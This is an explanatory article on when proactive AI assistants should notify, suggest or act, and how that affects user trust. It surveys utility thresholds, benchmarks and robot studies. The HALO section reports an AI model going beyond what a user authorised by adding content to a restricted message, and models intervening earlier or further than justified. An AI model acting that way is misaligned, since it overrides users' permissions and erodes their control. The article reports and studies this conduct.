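# When AI assistants should volunteer help, and how it affects user trust

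## What proactive assistance and trust mean

Proactive assistance is help that software starts without an explicit request. Most digital assistants instead wait for the user to type a question or speak a command. Researchers in human-computer interaction have worked on proactive assistants for decades, mostly with prototypes, and in September 2026 Meta and OpenAI released proactive assistants to the public. Much of the research concerns trust, because people tend to stop using an assistant they distrust and fail to catch its mistakes when they trust it too much.

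Suppose an assistant has access to someone's calendar, and a new meeting conflicts with a dentist's appointment on Thursday at three. The assistant can stay silent, mention the conflict, or propose moving the meeting to Friday at ten and wait for a yes. It can also move the meeting without asking, in which case the user learns of the change afterwards.

### Help without a request

Reactive assistance is help given only after a request, as when a user asks "do I have any clashes this week?" and the assistant answers. Assistance is proactive when the assistant mentions a clash, proposes a new time or moves the meeting without being asked. Any unrequested step, from a short notice to a completed action, is an intervention. Researchers use the term mixed-initiative interaction when the user and the system share a task and either can take the next step.

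In *The Role of Trust in Proactive Conversational Assistants*, Kraus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) complain that the field has no clear definition of "proactive" and that most researchers apply the word to anything a system initiates. One line of dialogue research counts a system as proactive if it adds the arrival time when someone asks when a train leaves. Another counts a chatbot that changes the subject. A narrower definition, from Nothdurft and colleagues, requires the system to act in anticipation of a future situation, not merely respond to a present one. The calendar warning clearly meets this definition, but the arrival time is a borderline case.

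Interventions also differ in their level of initiative, or how far they go. The usual scale derives from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation, which run from no assistance to a machine that works entirely by itself. Isbell and Pierce later reduced these to five levels for everyday software. At the lowest level, the user does everything. The next three are an alert (pay attention), a notification (pay attention to this) and a suggestion (here are your options). At the highest level, the system does the whole job. Kraus and colleagues merged alerts with notifications, leaving three proactive levels (notifying, suggesting and acting for the user) above purely reactive help.

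Kraus and colleagues' assistant was a small humanoid robot that sat beside a laptop and helped people plan do-it-yourself projects. One step was to choose a tool for joining the parts of a nesting box. At the suggesting level, the robot recommended the cordless screwdriver, explained that it saves the most time, and asked whether to go with it. At the top level, it announced "I have chosen the solution with the cordless screwdriver" and the screen moved on to the next step. The researchers call only this top level "intervention", a narrower use of the word than the one above.

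The difference between notifying and suggesting is easy to underestimate. A user can ignore a notification but has to answer a suggestion, even if only with "no". Each step from notifying toward acting on the user's behalf also takes some control away from the user and makes mistakes more serious. If an assistant wrongly reports a calendar clash, the user only has to glance at the calendar, but if it wrongly moves a meeting, the user has to apologize to everyone who was going to attend. How an assistant should weigh the harm from such mistakes against the likely benefit of helping is a problem in decision theory.

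### Trust, reliance and reliability

Most of this research uses the definition of trust from Lee and See's 2004 review of the literature on trust in automation. They defined it as a person's attitude that someone or something will help them reach a goal when they face uncertainty and are vulnerable. Trust is therefore a state of mind rather than an action, and it matters only when the user has something to lose. A user needs little trust to let an assistant display Thursday's appointments, but more to let it write to an important client about rescheduling.

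Mayer and colleagues, who studied trust inside organisations, instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. This definition fits the top of the ladder rather well, since a user whose assistant acts without asking may see the step only once it is done.

Hoff and Bashir divide trust into three layers: a person's general tendency to trust machines, trust that depends on the situation (the task, the person's mood and self-confidence), and trust based on what the person has learned about the system. Learned trust starts with reputation and other prior knowledge, then changes during use. A user who has never opened the calendar assistant therefore already trusts it to some degree, for reasons that have little to do with how well it handles calendars.

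Reliance is whether the user accepts, checks or rejects the help. Reliability is how often the assistant is right on the task at hand. Trust, reliance and reliability don't always match, and one can be high while another is low. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may put high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice. A person may also distrust a system but have to rely on it, for example because their employer has replaced the scheduling desk with it.

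Trust is calibrated when it matches the assistant's reliability. Whether the user relied on the help appropriately is a question about single decisions, and it has four possible answers. In the calendar case, where the assistant proposes Friday at ten:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant is right (the slot suits everyone) | Appropriate reliance: the clash is gone | Underreliance: the user hunts for a slot that the assistant had already found |
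| Assistant is wrong (a key colleague is away on Friday) | Overreliance: the meeting goes ahead without the colleague | Appropriate rejection: the user catches the error |

Underreliance can be as harmful as overreliance. Kraus and colleagues give the example of a fire detector that raises so many false alarms that people stop using it. Proactive assistants run the same risk, because every pointless notice the user didn't request works like a false alarm.

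Calibrated trust is different from appropriate reliance, which, on the definition Raees and Papangelis adopt, requires telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Suppose an assistant's calendar proposals are right nine times in ten, and a user believes exactly that and accepts every one. The user's trust is perfectly calibrated, but they still accept every wrong proposal. Raees and Papangelis make much the same point about highly accurate systems, where people who follow all of the advice may do well on average but are merely complying. Knowing the average accuracy may help a user decide how often to check, but it doesn't identify which proposals are wrong.

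### How studies measure trust

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so mostly they ask. Participants use a system and then say how far they agree with statements about it. One common instrument is the Trust in Automated Systems scale, which yields an overall impression. Another, by Madsen and Gregor, splits trust into five components. Applied to the calendar assistant, they come to roughly this:

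- Perceived understandability: the user can form a picture of how the assistant picks a slot, and can predict what it will do next.
- Perceived technical competence: the user thinks it handles the job well, with the right information.
- Perceived reliability: the user expects it to work the same way every time.
- Personal attachment: the user likes the assistant and would miss it.
- Faith: the user would go along with it even in a situation where it has no track record.

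The first three make up cognition-based trust, which rests on the user's judgement of what the system does. Attachment and faith make up affect-based trust, which rests on feeling. According to Kraus and colleagues, cognition-based trust is more short-term and depends mostly on whether the system functions and is easy to use, while affect-based trust grows through frequent use over a long time. A single laboratory session can therefore give a fair picture of whether people find an assistant competent, but it provides little evidence about attachment, which has had no time to form.

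The components are also useful because an intervention can raise one while lowering another. If the assistant moves the meeting correctly but gives no reason, the user may rate it as more competent but less understandable, and an overall trust score might hardly change.

All five components describe perceptions, and three have "perceived" in their names because a user can rate an assistant as reliable when it is not. Researchers can instead watch what people do. In the standard set-up, called a judge-advisor system, a person has to make a decision, an AI gives advice, and the researchers record whether the person follows it. Often the procedure has several steps so that they can see whether the advice changed an earlier answer. If they also know which advice was correct, they can place each decision in one of the four cells of the table.

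The questionnaire and the behaviour disagree for several reasons. A trust score sums up a broad impression, while people decide whether to rely on advice case by case. They also accept advice for reasons other than trust, such as haste or having no alternative. Neither a high trust score nor a high acceptance rate shows whether the advice was good, so acceptance alone is a poor measure too. Raees and Papangelis criticise a recurring mistake in which some studies record agreement with the AI, or switches to its answer, without separating good advice from bad.

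Fairly few studies make the separation. The two searched for experiments from 2018 onwards and got 729 results, of which 22 remained after screening for studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics. Novices took part in 20 of the 22, so even the better-measured research is mostly about people who are new to the task. Seven of the studies used a simulated AI.

Proactive help can make reliance harder to measure. Users accept or reject a suggestion, which leaves a clear record, but they may make no such decision when the assistant acts for them. The only evidence of reliance is then whether they later check or undo the action, and a user who does neither may trust the assistant, be busy, or be unaware that it acted.

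### The Office Assistant

Nearly every discussion of unrequested help mentions Clippit, the animated paperclip that served as the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office. Kraus and colleagues cite it as the case in which misused proactivity drove users away. It interrupted people at the wrong moments while they were working, offered useless help, and was highly obtrusive.

Yorke-Smith, who worked on later assistants, proposed that a proactive assistant should advance the user's own interests, be aware of the current situation, stay under the user's control, make its actions understandable and not interfere with what the user is doing. Clippit became the standard example of failure because it broke several of these principles at once. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about any one of them. Its failure does not show whether better timing would have rescued the bad advice, or whether people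 would have tolerated the interruptions if the advice had been good. Answering those questions requires experiments that vary one thing at a time.

### Assistants in use in late 2026

OpenAI's dots are the most fully documented of the new products. A dot is an "always-on" agent inside ChatGPT with its own cloud computer. According to the *ChatGPT release notes*, the user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it can do on its own. OpenAI launched dots for its more expensive plans on September 29, 2026, and extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on December 2.

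OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of unrequested help that cover most of the ladder. A dot detects an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. It finds a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts. It detects that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Since late October, some American users have also received text messages from their dots with updates that may be relevant to them.

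Between conversations, a dot looks through the connected apps for ways to help, using tools that can read but not change anything. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes this from OpenAI's launch page, along with the story of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. Because he had to approve it, this counts as a suggestion rather than acting for the user, but nearly all of the work was already done, and approving a finished invoice is much easier than checking it.

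Approval is the main safeguard in OpenAI's descriptions, and users can set how much approval to require. For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists an "Always ask" option, under which ChatGPT asks even before it reads, and a looser one that allows reading without asking. The strict option limits proactive help, since software that needs permission each time it reads the calendar will notice few clashes. Users can also control work already under way. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes a new activity view in which users can monitor, stop or redirect what their dots are doing.

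Some forms of unrequested help are more modest than dots. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, a beta feature suggests the user's next message. Pressing Tab accepts the text, but the user still has to send it. Pulse, a preview that OpenAI introduced in 2025, offers personalised updates. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* says that some of these will be unhelpful, such as tips for a project the user has already finished.

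Meta launched Muse, its personal agent, for adults in the United States on September 8, 2026. Meta (2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps with people's goals and suggests ideas", and people can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Once a person shares a goal, Muse makes a plan and then, in the company's words, "advances the work on its own" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026). It can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate. This help can be both reactive and proactive. A user who asks for help setting up a business has requested help with that goal, but hasn't asked Muse to fill out a particular form. The help is therefore reactive in relation to the goal but proactive at the level of individual steps, where a mistake would happen.

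The same question applies to agents in team chats. Reynar quotes OpenAI's launch page on the company's own offices: "A bug appears in Slack, and dots immediately start investigating." ChatGPT users can also set up an automation that starts when something changes in a connected app, such as one that writes a summary whenever new information arrives in a channel. Separately, OpenAI offers workspace agents that a whole team shares in ChatGPT or Slack. These agents ask for approval "when needed". OpenAI's sales staff use one to research new leads and draft follow-up emails in a salesperson's inbox.

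Two early reviewers liked the help. Ortiz, who calls herself one of the biggest sceptics of agents, set up a dot on a whim and was "honestly amazed" by the observations it began to flag. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, thinks unprompted nudges will make this generation of assistants succeed, because people who can ask for anything often don't ask at all. He also expects users to switch off an assistant that nudges too much or seems to know too much. Neither reviewer measured how often the nudges were wrong or how often they would have noticed the errors.

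Siegler also writes about trust, by which he mostly means whether people will give Meta, OpenAI or a startup access to their email. Kraus and colleagues cite research in which people used "trust" in conversational agents to mean either performance or privacy. A person can be quite sure that Muse would find the right slot on Friday and still not want Meta to see their dentist's appointment.

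## Deciding whether to step in

An assistant can read a user's calendar without knowing what the user wants. If two meetings clash, the user may not have noticed, or may have already decided to skip one. The assistant has to choose what to do before it knows which is true. Most work on this choice starts from Horvitz's rule in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) that software should act on its own only if it expects this to leave the user better off than doing nothing. *When Should the Agent Speak?* (An, 2026), a survey of always-on assistants such as smart glasses, still organises the field around nearly the same rule, that the assistant should intervene only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm from interrupting.

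### The threshold for acting

Suppose the assistant can either move the meeting or leave it alone, and the user either wants it moved or doesn't. That makes four outcomes. Horvitz gives each one a utility, a number for how good the outcome is for the user. With invented numbers:

| | User wants the meeting moved | User doesn't want it moved |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant moves it | 10 | 0 |
| Assistant leaves it alone | 2 | 6 |

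Leaving the meeting alone is still worth 2 when the user wanted it moved, because the user can move it by hand.

Let p be the probability that the user wants the meeting moved, given everything the assistant can observe. The expected utility of each option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

- Moving the meeting: 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p
- Leaving it alone: 2p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 4p

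If p is 0.2, moving the meeting is worth 2 and leaving it alone is worth 5.2, so the assistant should stay out of it. If p is 0.8, moving is worth 8 and leaving it alone only 2.8. The options are equally good when 10p = 6 − 4p, which gives p = 0.43. Horvitz calls this threshold p*, and the same algebra with any four utilities gives:

p* = [u(no act, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted)] / ([u(no act, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted)] + [u(act, wanted) − u(no act, wanted)])

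The bracket that appears twice is the harm of an unwanted step compared with doing nothing, here 6 − 0 = 6. The other bracket is the benefit of a wanted step, here 10 − 2 = 8. The threshold is the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit, or 6/14. When harm and benefit are equal, the assistant should act whenever the user is more likely than not to want help.

The threshold changes with the situation. If the user is deep in other work, an unwanted change to the calendar is more annoying, and its utility might fall from 0 to −4. The harm is then 10, and p* rises to 10/18, or 0.56. Horvitz also gives cases that lower the threshold. On a bigger screen, an unneeded calendar window covers less of what the user is looking at. A user in a hurry loses more when wanted help doesn't come, so if the utility of that outcome falls from 2 to −2, p* drops to 0.33. An assistant should therefore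 step in sooner when someone is rushing to sort out their calendar and hold back longer when they are rushing to finish a report, but it may struggle to tell the two situations apart.

The decision to step in also depends on how good the help would be. The probability p covers only whether the user wants the meeting moved, not whether the assistant will pick a good slot. Suppose it picks a good slot 80% of the time, and a bad one is worth −5. Moving the meeting when the user wants it moved is then worth 7 on average instead of 10, and p* rises to 0.55. If two assistants are equally good at reading the user, the one that is worse at the job should therefore be more certain that the user wants help before it steps in.

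### Asking first

The assistant can also ask, "Shall I move the meeting?" We return to the original numbers and assume that asking is worth 8 if the user wants the move and 4 if not. Asking is slightly worse than making a move the user wants, because the user has to answer, but much better than moving a meeting that should have stayed put. The expected utility of asking is 8p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 4p.

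With these numbers, the assistant should stay silent when p is below 0.25, ask when it is between 0.25 and 0.67, and act when it is above 0.67. At the old threshold of 0.43, asking is worth 5.7, while acting and staying silent are each worth 4.3. If questions were so irritating that asking was worth only 5 and 1, it would never be the best choice.

The method extends to any number of options. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) plots each option's utility against p as a straight line, and the assistant picks the option whose line is highest at the current p. The lines for options i and j cross at p = (uᵢ − uⱼ)/(dⱼ − dᵢ), where u is an option's value when the user doesn't want help, and d is how much that value changes if the user does. For silence and asking, this is (6 − 4)/(4 − (−4)), or 0.25 again.

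### LookOut

Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, a scheduling agent for Microsoft Outlook. Whenever the user opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. Horvitz's team had initially trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save.

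Several features limited the damage from wrong guesses. If LookOut couldn't work out the date and time of a meeting, it opened the most likely week instead of guessing an hour. If the user didn't answer a question, it waited for a time that depended on its estimate of how likely the user was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Users could also state their own utilities or directly set the thresholds for asking and acting.

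LookOut also delayed its offers. Horvitz's team recorded how long several users looked at an email before calling up the scheduling tools, and found that longer messages needed longer delays, though the relationship was not linear. LookOut could also learn how long an individual user tended to take, and it continued to collect examples for its classifier by recording which emails led the user to open the calendar.

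Horvitz's paper reports no experiment on whether people worked better with LookOut or trusted it more. It shows that engineers could build the rule into ordinary software in 1999, but somebody still had to choose the default utilities.

### What the rule leaves out

The four utilities cover only the current decision. But a user who has just had to undo an unwanted change is likely to be less patient with the next offer, and may dismiss it even if it is good.

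The example can include that loss. Suppose the user will want help on 15 later occasions, each accepted offer is worth 8 points more than no help, and one unwanted step now lowers the chance that the user accepts each later offer by 5 percentage points. The expected loss is 15 × 0.05 × 8 = 6 points. An unwanted step is then worth −6 instead of 0, the harm doubles to 12, and p* rises from 0.43 to 12/20, or 0.60. If the user is also busy, p* rises to 0.67.

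The case for asking also gets stronger. Asking is now best from 0.25 to 0.83 if an unneeded question does no lasting damage, and from 0.40 to 0.80 if each one lowers later acceptance by 2 points.

A good step may also make later help more welcome. If it added 6 points of its own, p* would fall back to 0.46. These numbers are guesses, and an assistant's designers would have to measure how strong each effect is. The calculation also assumes that the later offers are worth accepting. If the assistant is often wrong, a user who becomes more sceptical loses little, and their trust may become better calibrated.

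Tang and colleagues handle such effects by modelling a sequence of decisions in which every action changes the situation the assistant faces next. They also give silence its own value, because an assistant that stays silent can watch for longer and step in later. At p = 0.5 in the original example, acting is worth 5, asking 6 and permanent silence 4. Suppose an email due in ten minutes will settle whether the user wants the meeting moved, and that moving it then is worth 9 instead of 10. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.5, more than any of the other options. An assistant that only checks whether p is above the threshold would overlook the value of waiting.

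However, staying silent makes it harder for an assistant to learn when to help. It can detect a rejection after a bad offer, but when it says nothing, it usually can't tell whether the user needed help. Tang and colleagues warn that an assistant trained only on visible acceptances will favour moments when people easily say yes and may overlook people who would have benefited. LookOut partly avoided this problem because it could detect when people opened the calendar by hand.

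Tang and colleagues also object to treating a lack of permission as one more disadvantage to weigh, because in a pure utility calculation a large enough benefit could justify an action the user has forbidden. They would instead remove unauthorised actions from the options before comparing utilities, although the assistant could still ask for permission.

### How language-model agents decide

An describes two bodies of research that have hardly cited each other. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers rigorously analysed how much interruptions disrupt users, but their software could do little to help. Since 2024, others have built capable agents on language models, but An says they have rediscovered only parts of the earlier analysis.

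The simplest modern design gives a language model a log of what the user has been doing and lets it propose a task or propose nothing. *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProactiveBench, a benchmark for testing such models. Its test set contains 233 events from coding, writing and daily life, drawn from records of real computer use. A language model trained on human judgments scores the agents. To collect those judgments, the researchers had several models propose tasks for a set of events. Three annotators then accepted or rejected each proposal, or rejected all of them if the user seemed to need nothing. On held-out cases, the scoring model agreed with the annotators with an F1 score of 91.8%.

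*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) explains how precision and recall are calculated on ProactiveBench. Precision is the share of the agent's proposals that the judge accepts. Recall is the number of accepted proposals divided by the sum of accepted proposals and silences that the judge rejects. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). The best model in 2025, a small Qwen model that Lu and colleagues had trained for the task, reached an F1 of 66.47%. Its recall was 100%, so it almost never kept quiet when it should have spoken, but its precision was just under 50%, so the judge rejected about half of its proposals.

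More recent agents apply something close to Horvitz's rule. In *PRISM* (2026), Fu, Tan and colleagues have a model estimate both the probability that the user needs help and the probability that they would accept an offer. The agent speaks only if the chance of acceptance is at least

C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + p(need) × C(missed help)),

where the Cs are costs. With the harm of 6 and benefit of 8 from the calendar example, a user who certainly needs help gives a threshold of 6/14, the same 0.43 as before. If the need is only 50% likely, the threshold rises to 0.60. When an estimate falls close to the threshold, a slower round of reasoning takes another look, which happens in about 11% of cases.

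The formula needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that when the model estimates a 70% chance that the user wants help, the user should want it about 70% of the time. Fu and colleagues tested the formula without calibration, using an untrained model's raw estimates. It reached an F1 of 70.29%, worse than the 80.74% from a plain cut-off of 0.5. A threshold based on the costs alone reached only 46.83%, because the agent missed most of the moments when it should have helped.

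After training, the system reached 86.61%. That score isn't directly comparable with 66.47%, because Fu and colleagues replaced the original judge with a majority vote of three language models. Human experts scored the same system at 84.85%, with roughly a quarter of its proposals still rejected.

Running a large model every few seconds is expensive as well. The desktop demo of Lu and colleagues checks for something to do every 15 seconds by default, or 240 times an hour, and each check requires a paid model call even when the demo decides to do nothing. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead used a small graph model that links each event to the files, applications and web pages involved. It estimates the probability that help is warranted and ranks the items that matter. If the probability reaches 0.5, a language model writes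 the suggestion. The graph model has only 1.16 million parameters and takes 11 milliseconds per event.

The setup raised F1 on ProactiveBench for all 14 language models the researchers tried, by 16.7 points on average. Under the original judge, two of these models scored 72.07% and 70.68%, while the versions Lu and colleagues had trained scored 66.25% and 66.47%. Better timing explains only a small part of the gain, since the average score fell by just 3.2 points when Liu and colleagues kept the ranked items but had the language model write a suggestion at every event. Still, using a fixed trigger of 0.5 amounts to assuming that harm and benefit are equal for every user at every moment.

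### Budgets for interruptions

Designers can also limit interruptions without estimating how disruptive each one would be. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) gave agents an interruption budget, a cap on how many optional questions they could ask during a task. They tested eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users, who revealed what they wanted only when asked.

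Some questions demand more of the user than others, so the researchers also scored how much attention each one takes. Each question gets 1 point, plus up to 1 if it is hard to read and up to 1 if it wasn't worth asking, for instance because the agent could have looked up the answer. A language model assigns the extra points. When annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, they found the one with more points more tiring in 75% of the cases where they had a preference.

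Limiting agents to one, two or three questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by 73%, 52% and 36%, respectively. The agents kept 49%, 71% and 80% of the improvement in task score that came from asking unlimited questions. Their total scores were 86–94% of those with unlimited questions, but they would have earned much of that without asking anything. Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how much the user minds being asked.

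Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%. Zhang and colleagues also tried a gate similar to Horvitz's rule, which weighed the estimated information gained from a question against the burden of asking it. The gate didn't reduce the demand on attention. A hard cap may be cruder than a utility calculation, but it works even when the model is bad at judging the value of its own questions.

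The best cap depended on the model. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much per unit of the user's attention as any other model tested. Assuming one plausible value for that attention, the three most efficient models did best with a cap of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a cap of one.

### Timing in group conversations

In a group, a badly timed message interrupts several people at once, and they may disagree about when it would have been welcome. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 89 people hold 35 unscripted typed conversations about research topics or plans for trips and events. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that an AI could usefully have contributed, and marked the ideal point and acceptable window for each. Because each message was fixed in advance, the test measures timing separately from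 the ability to think of something useful.

When the 15 models were given the whole conversation, they placed a message at some participant's ideal point 57.8% of the time. That fell to 19.0% when they received the conversation one turn at a time, as they would in real use. Of these live placements, 46.4% came before any participant's window had opened, and only 1.0% came after every window had closed. Outsiders who made the same live decisions also struggled, hitting an ideal point 23.7% of the time and stepping in too early in 39.7% of cases.

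The models' written reasoning helps to explain the errors. In 92.8% of cases, the models justified speaking by saying the message was relevant to the current turn. They compared speaking now with waiting for a better moment in only 0.14% of cases. They mostly treated relevance as a sufficient reason to speak and left out the value of waiting, which Tang and colleagues include in their framework. Seeing five turns ahead raised the score only slightly, to 22.4%.

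Participants all chose the same ideal point for only 30% of the messages, although 77% had at least one point that everyone found acceptable. Wang and colleagues therefore count a model as correct if it satisfies any participant. The live scores were low even by this lenient standard.

Another group benchmark, *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), relies much more on language models. It contains 3,244 decisions from online software discussions, meetings and synthetic conversations, and silence is correct in exactly half of them. Language models produced the initial labels, people reviewed 694 ambiguous cases, and a language model judged the results. A high score therefore largely shows that a model agrees with other models about when to speak.

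An assistant can also make a mistimed contribution less disruptive by asking permission before it speaks. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a speech agent for live group conversations that can either speak up or raise a hand and wait for permission. Participants' average rating for "not intrusive" was 3.57 when the agent spoke up and 4.70 when it raised a hand. But every group tried the version that speaks up first, so some of the difference may come from people getting used to the agent. In Horvitz's terms, raising a hand does less harm when nobody wants the contribution, so the agent can do it at a lower probability that the contribution is wanted.

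### When more intervention helps

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on stepping in too often. The researchers built 400 scenarios in simulated email, calendar, chat, contacts and wallet apps, each with a need that the agent might notice, such as a missing prerequisite for a trip. Ten models could search the user's records before choosing to stay silent, alert the user, prepare something or carry out an action. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses, one annotator per response, and counted silence as acceptable when restraint was right.

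The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, produced acceptable responses 72.88% of the time. Across all ten models, 61.20% of the rejected responses came too early or went further than the situation justified. Responses came too early almost three times as often as they came too late.

It would be easy to conclude that assistants should simply intervene less, but two comparisons in HALO point in opposite directions. Pei and colleagues matched pairs of models on the same moments in the same scenarios:

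| Comparison | Change in intervention rate | Change in acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| From Qwen 3.5 9B to Qwen 3.8 27B | +27.36 points | +14.43 points |
| From Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro | +28.89 points | −14.77 points |

In the Gemini pair, the model that intervened more gained 5.94 points from interventions that annotators accepted, but lost 20.71 points by intervening when they would have accepted silence. In the Qwen pair, the extra interventions mostly replaced silence or help that was inadequate.

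The results for each model across all its responses suggest why. Annotators rejected nearly half of the smaller Qwen model's decisions to stay silent, but only about a quarter of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. The small Qwen model had been missing real needs, so it had more to gain from speaking up, while Gemini 3.8 Flash was often silent because there was nothing useful to do. The comparisons show that an assistant's intervention rate alone doesn't indicate whether its decisions are good. They don't prove that intervention frequency caused either change, since the models also differ in ability and in the records they chose to look up.

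Reading relevant records before alerting the user seems to matter a lot. Annotators accepted 59.0% of the alerts agents sent after doing so, compared with 40.8% of other alerts. The gap narrowed to about 9 percentage points when Pei and colleagues compared responses at the same moments and accounted for differences between models.

The limits of the user's permission also mattered. In one family scenario, the user's records authorised a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen 3.8 27B and Claude Opus 5.5 both correctly decided to act, and Qwen sent exactly those words. Claude had read the restriction but added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, which the annotator judged excessive.

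### What the benchmarks measure

Two assistants can have the same F1 score even when one serves the user better. In a hypothetical set of 100 moments, the user wants help at 50. One assistant offers help at all 100, and its offers are suitable whenever help is wanted. Another makes suitable offers at 25 of the 50 and stays silent the rest of the time. Both have an F1 of 66.7%. With the original calendar utilities, the first earns 500 points and the second 600. If the user is busy, the totals are 300 and 600. F1 doesn't reflect this difference because it gives no credit for correct silence and weighs a false alarm the same as a missed need.

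The problem gets worse when most moments in a test call for help. In *Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability* (2026), 68% of the 315 test moments do, so a rule that always makes a suggestion reaches an F1 of 81.1% without distinguishing those moments from the rest. False alarms are easier to see when researchers report them separately. In a test of phone assistants, *Perceive Before Reasoning* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 made a recommendation in 23.84% of the cases that needed none, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 61.11%. *ProAgentBench* (2026) treats precision as a measure of how disruptive interruptions are, but precision counts a needless notification during a coffee break the same as one during a presentation. The actual disruption depends on what the person was doing, which is why some researchers study interruptions during real tasks.

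Even a perfect score would show only that an assistant makes the choices annotators approve of. Lee and See define trust as involving uncertainty and vulnerability, but an annotator reading a stranger's activity log has nothing at stake. ProactiveBench annotators also judged proposed tasks before anyone had carried them out, so their acceptance of a proposal is weak evidence that they would rely on the result.

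Most of these tests also treat each decision separately. HALO resets the simulated apps before every decision, so an annotator judges an agent's tenth needless reminder as if it were the first. Such a score can't reflect the damage to later acceptance, which raised the threshold from 0.43 to 0.60 in the calendar example. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some users would find borderline help useful while others would find it intrusive. Their annotators had broadly similar backgrounds.

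Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring what users want by asking the people who had taken part in the conversations. However, those people gave their judgments afterwards, about messages that no AI had actually sent them. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym, which scores trust separately from task capability.

Tang and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't automatically train assistants to maximise acceptance, or even user trust. An assistant trained to win acceptance could just learn to offer help when people are in a hurry. An compares the situation with mobile health, where researchers randomise whether an app steps in at a given moment and then measure a short-term outcome they have already validated. General-purpose assistants have no agreed outcome of that kind, so developers still lack a reliable way to measure whether an assistant intervenes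 well.

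## Notifying, suggesting or acting

An assistant that has good reason to step in must still decide how far to go. The expected-utility rule can compare notifying, suggesting and acting, but it needs a number for how much each is worth to the user. One way to get these numbers is to keep the advice the same, vary how far the assistant goes, and ask people what they think of the assistant. Researchers have tried this with several robots.

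### From ten levels to four

Sheridan and Verplank published their ten levels of automation in 1978, in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Rau, Li and Liu (2013), in *Effects of a Social Robot's Autonomy and Group Orientation on Human Decision-Making*, adapted the list to robots, roughly like this:

1. The robot gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
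4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts, then always reports what it did.
8. It acts and reports only if asked.
9. It acts and reports only if it sees fit.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The list ranks machines by how much of a decision they take over. It leaves out who started the conversation, so a robot that recommends one tool is at level 4 whether or not anyone asked. It also has no level for a plain notification, because pointing out a problem doesn't take over any part of the decision.

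Isbell and Pierce's continuum fills that gap with alerts and notifications, but it merges the upper half of the list into one top step, acting for the user. This loses important distinctions for calendar software. The top step would include an assistant that gives the user a minute to object before it moves a meeting, one that moves the meeting and reports the change, and one that moves it and mentions the change only if asked.

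The four levels that Kraus and colleagues use have the same weakness. The clearest illustration comes from a household robot called Kurt, which Kraus, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Including Social Expectations for Trustworthy Proactive Human-Robot Dialogue*, tested with interactive videos. The user comes home and puts some shopping on the table, without asking for anything:

| Level | What the robot does | What the user can do |
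|---|---|---|
| None | Waits near the table | Ask for help or ignore the robot |
| Notification | Remarks that the user has been out shopping for groceries | Ask for help or ignore the remark |
| Suggestion | Makes the same remark and adds, "Do you want me to put them away for you?" | Accept or decline |
| Acting for the user | Makes the same remark, adds, "I will put them away for you", and starts | Let the robot continue or tell it to stop |

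The robot's notification is slightly strange, since the user presumably knows about the shopping. It works only if the user takes it as a hint that help is available.

### The nesting box experiment

The most detailed of these experiments included the robot that helped people choose tools for a nesting box. Kraus and colleagues first published it in 2020 and extended the analysis in 2021. They recruited 42 people in Germany, 37 of them students, with an average age of 26. Each person planned two do-it-yourself projects without building them, first the nesting box and then a wall candle holder made from copper tubes. Each project had five steps, and at each step the participant chose one of four tools or methods on the laptop.

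To motivate participants, the researchers scored every option from 0 to 30 for suitability, effort and speed, and showed participants their score after each choice. For joining the parts of the box, the cordless screwdriver earned full marks and the nail gun earned none.

Each participant used a robot with only one level of initiative, so there were 10 or 11 people per level. The robot gave the same advice at every level, recommending only the highest-scoring option. The suggesting robot made this recommendation straight away, while the reactive robot made it when asked for help and the notifying robot made it when the participant took up its notification.

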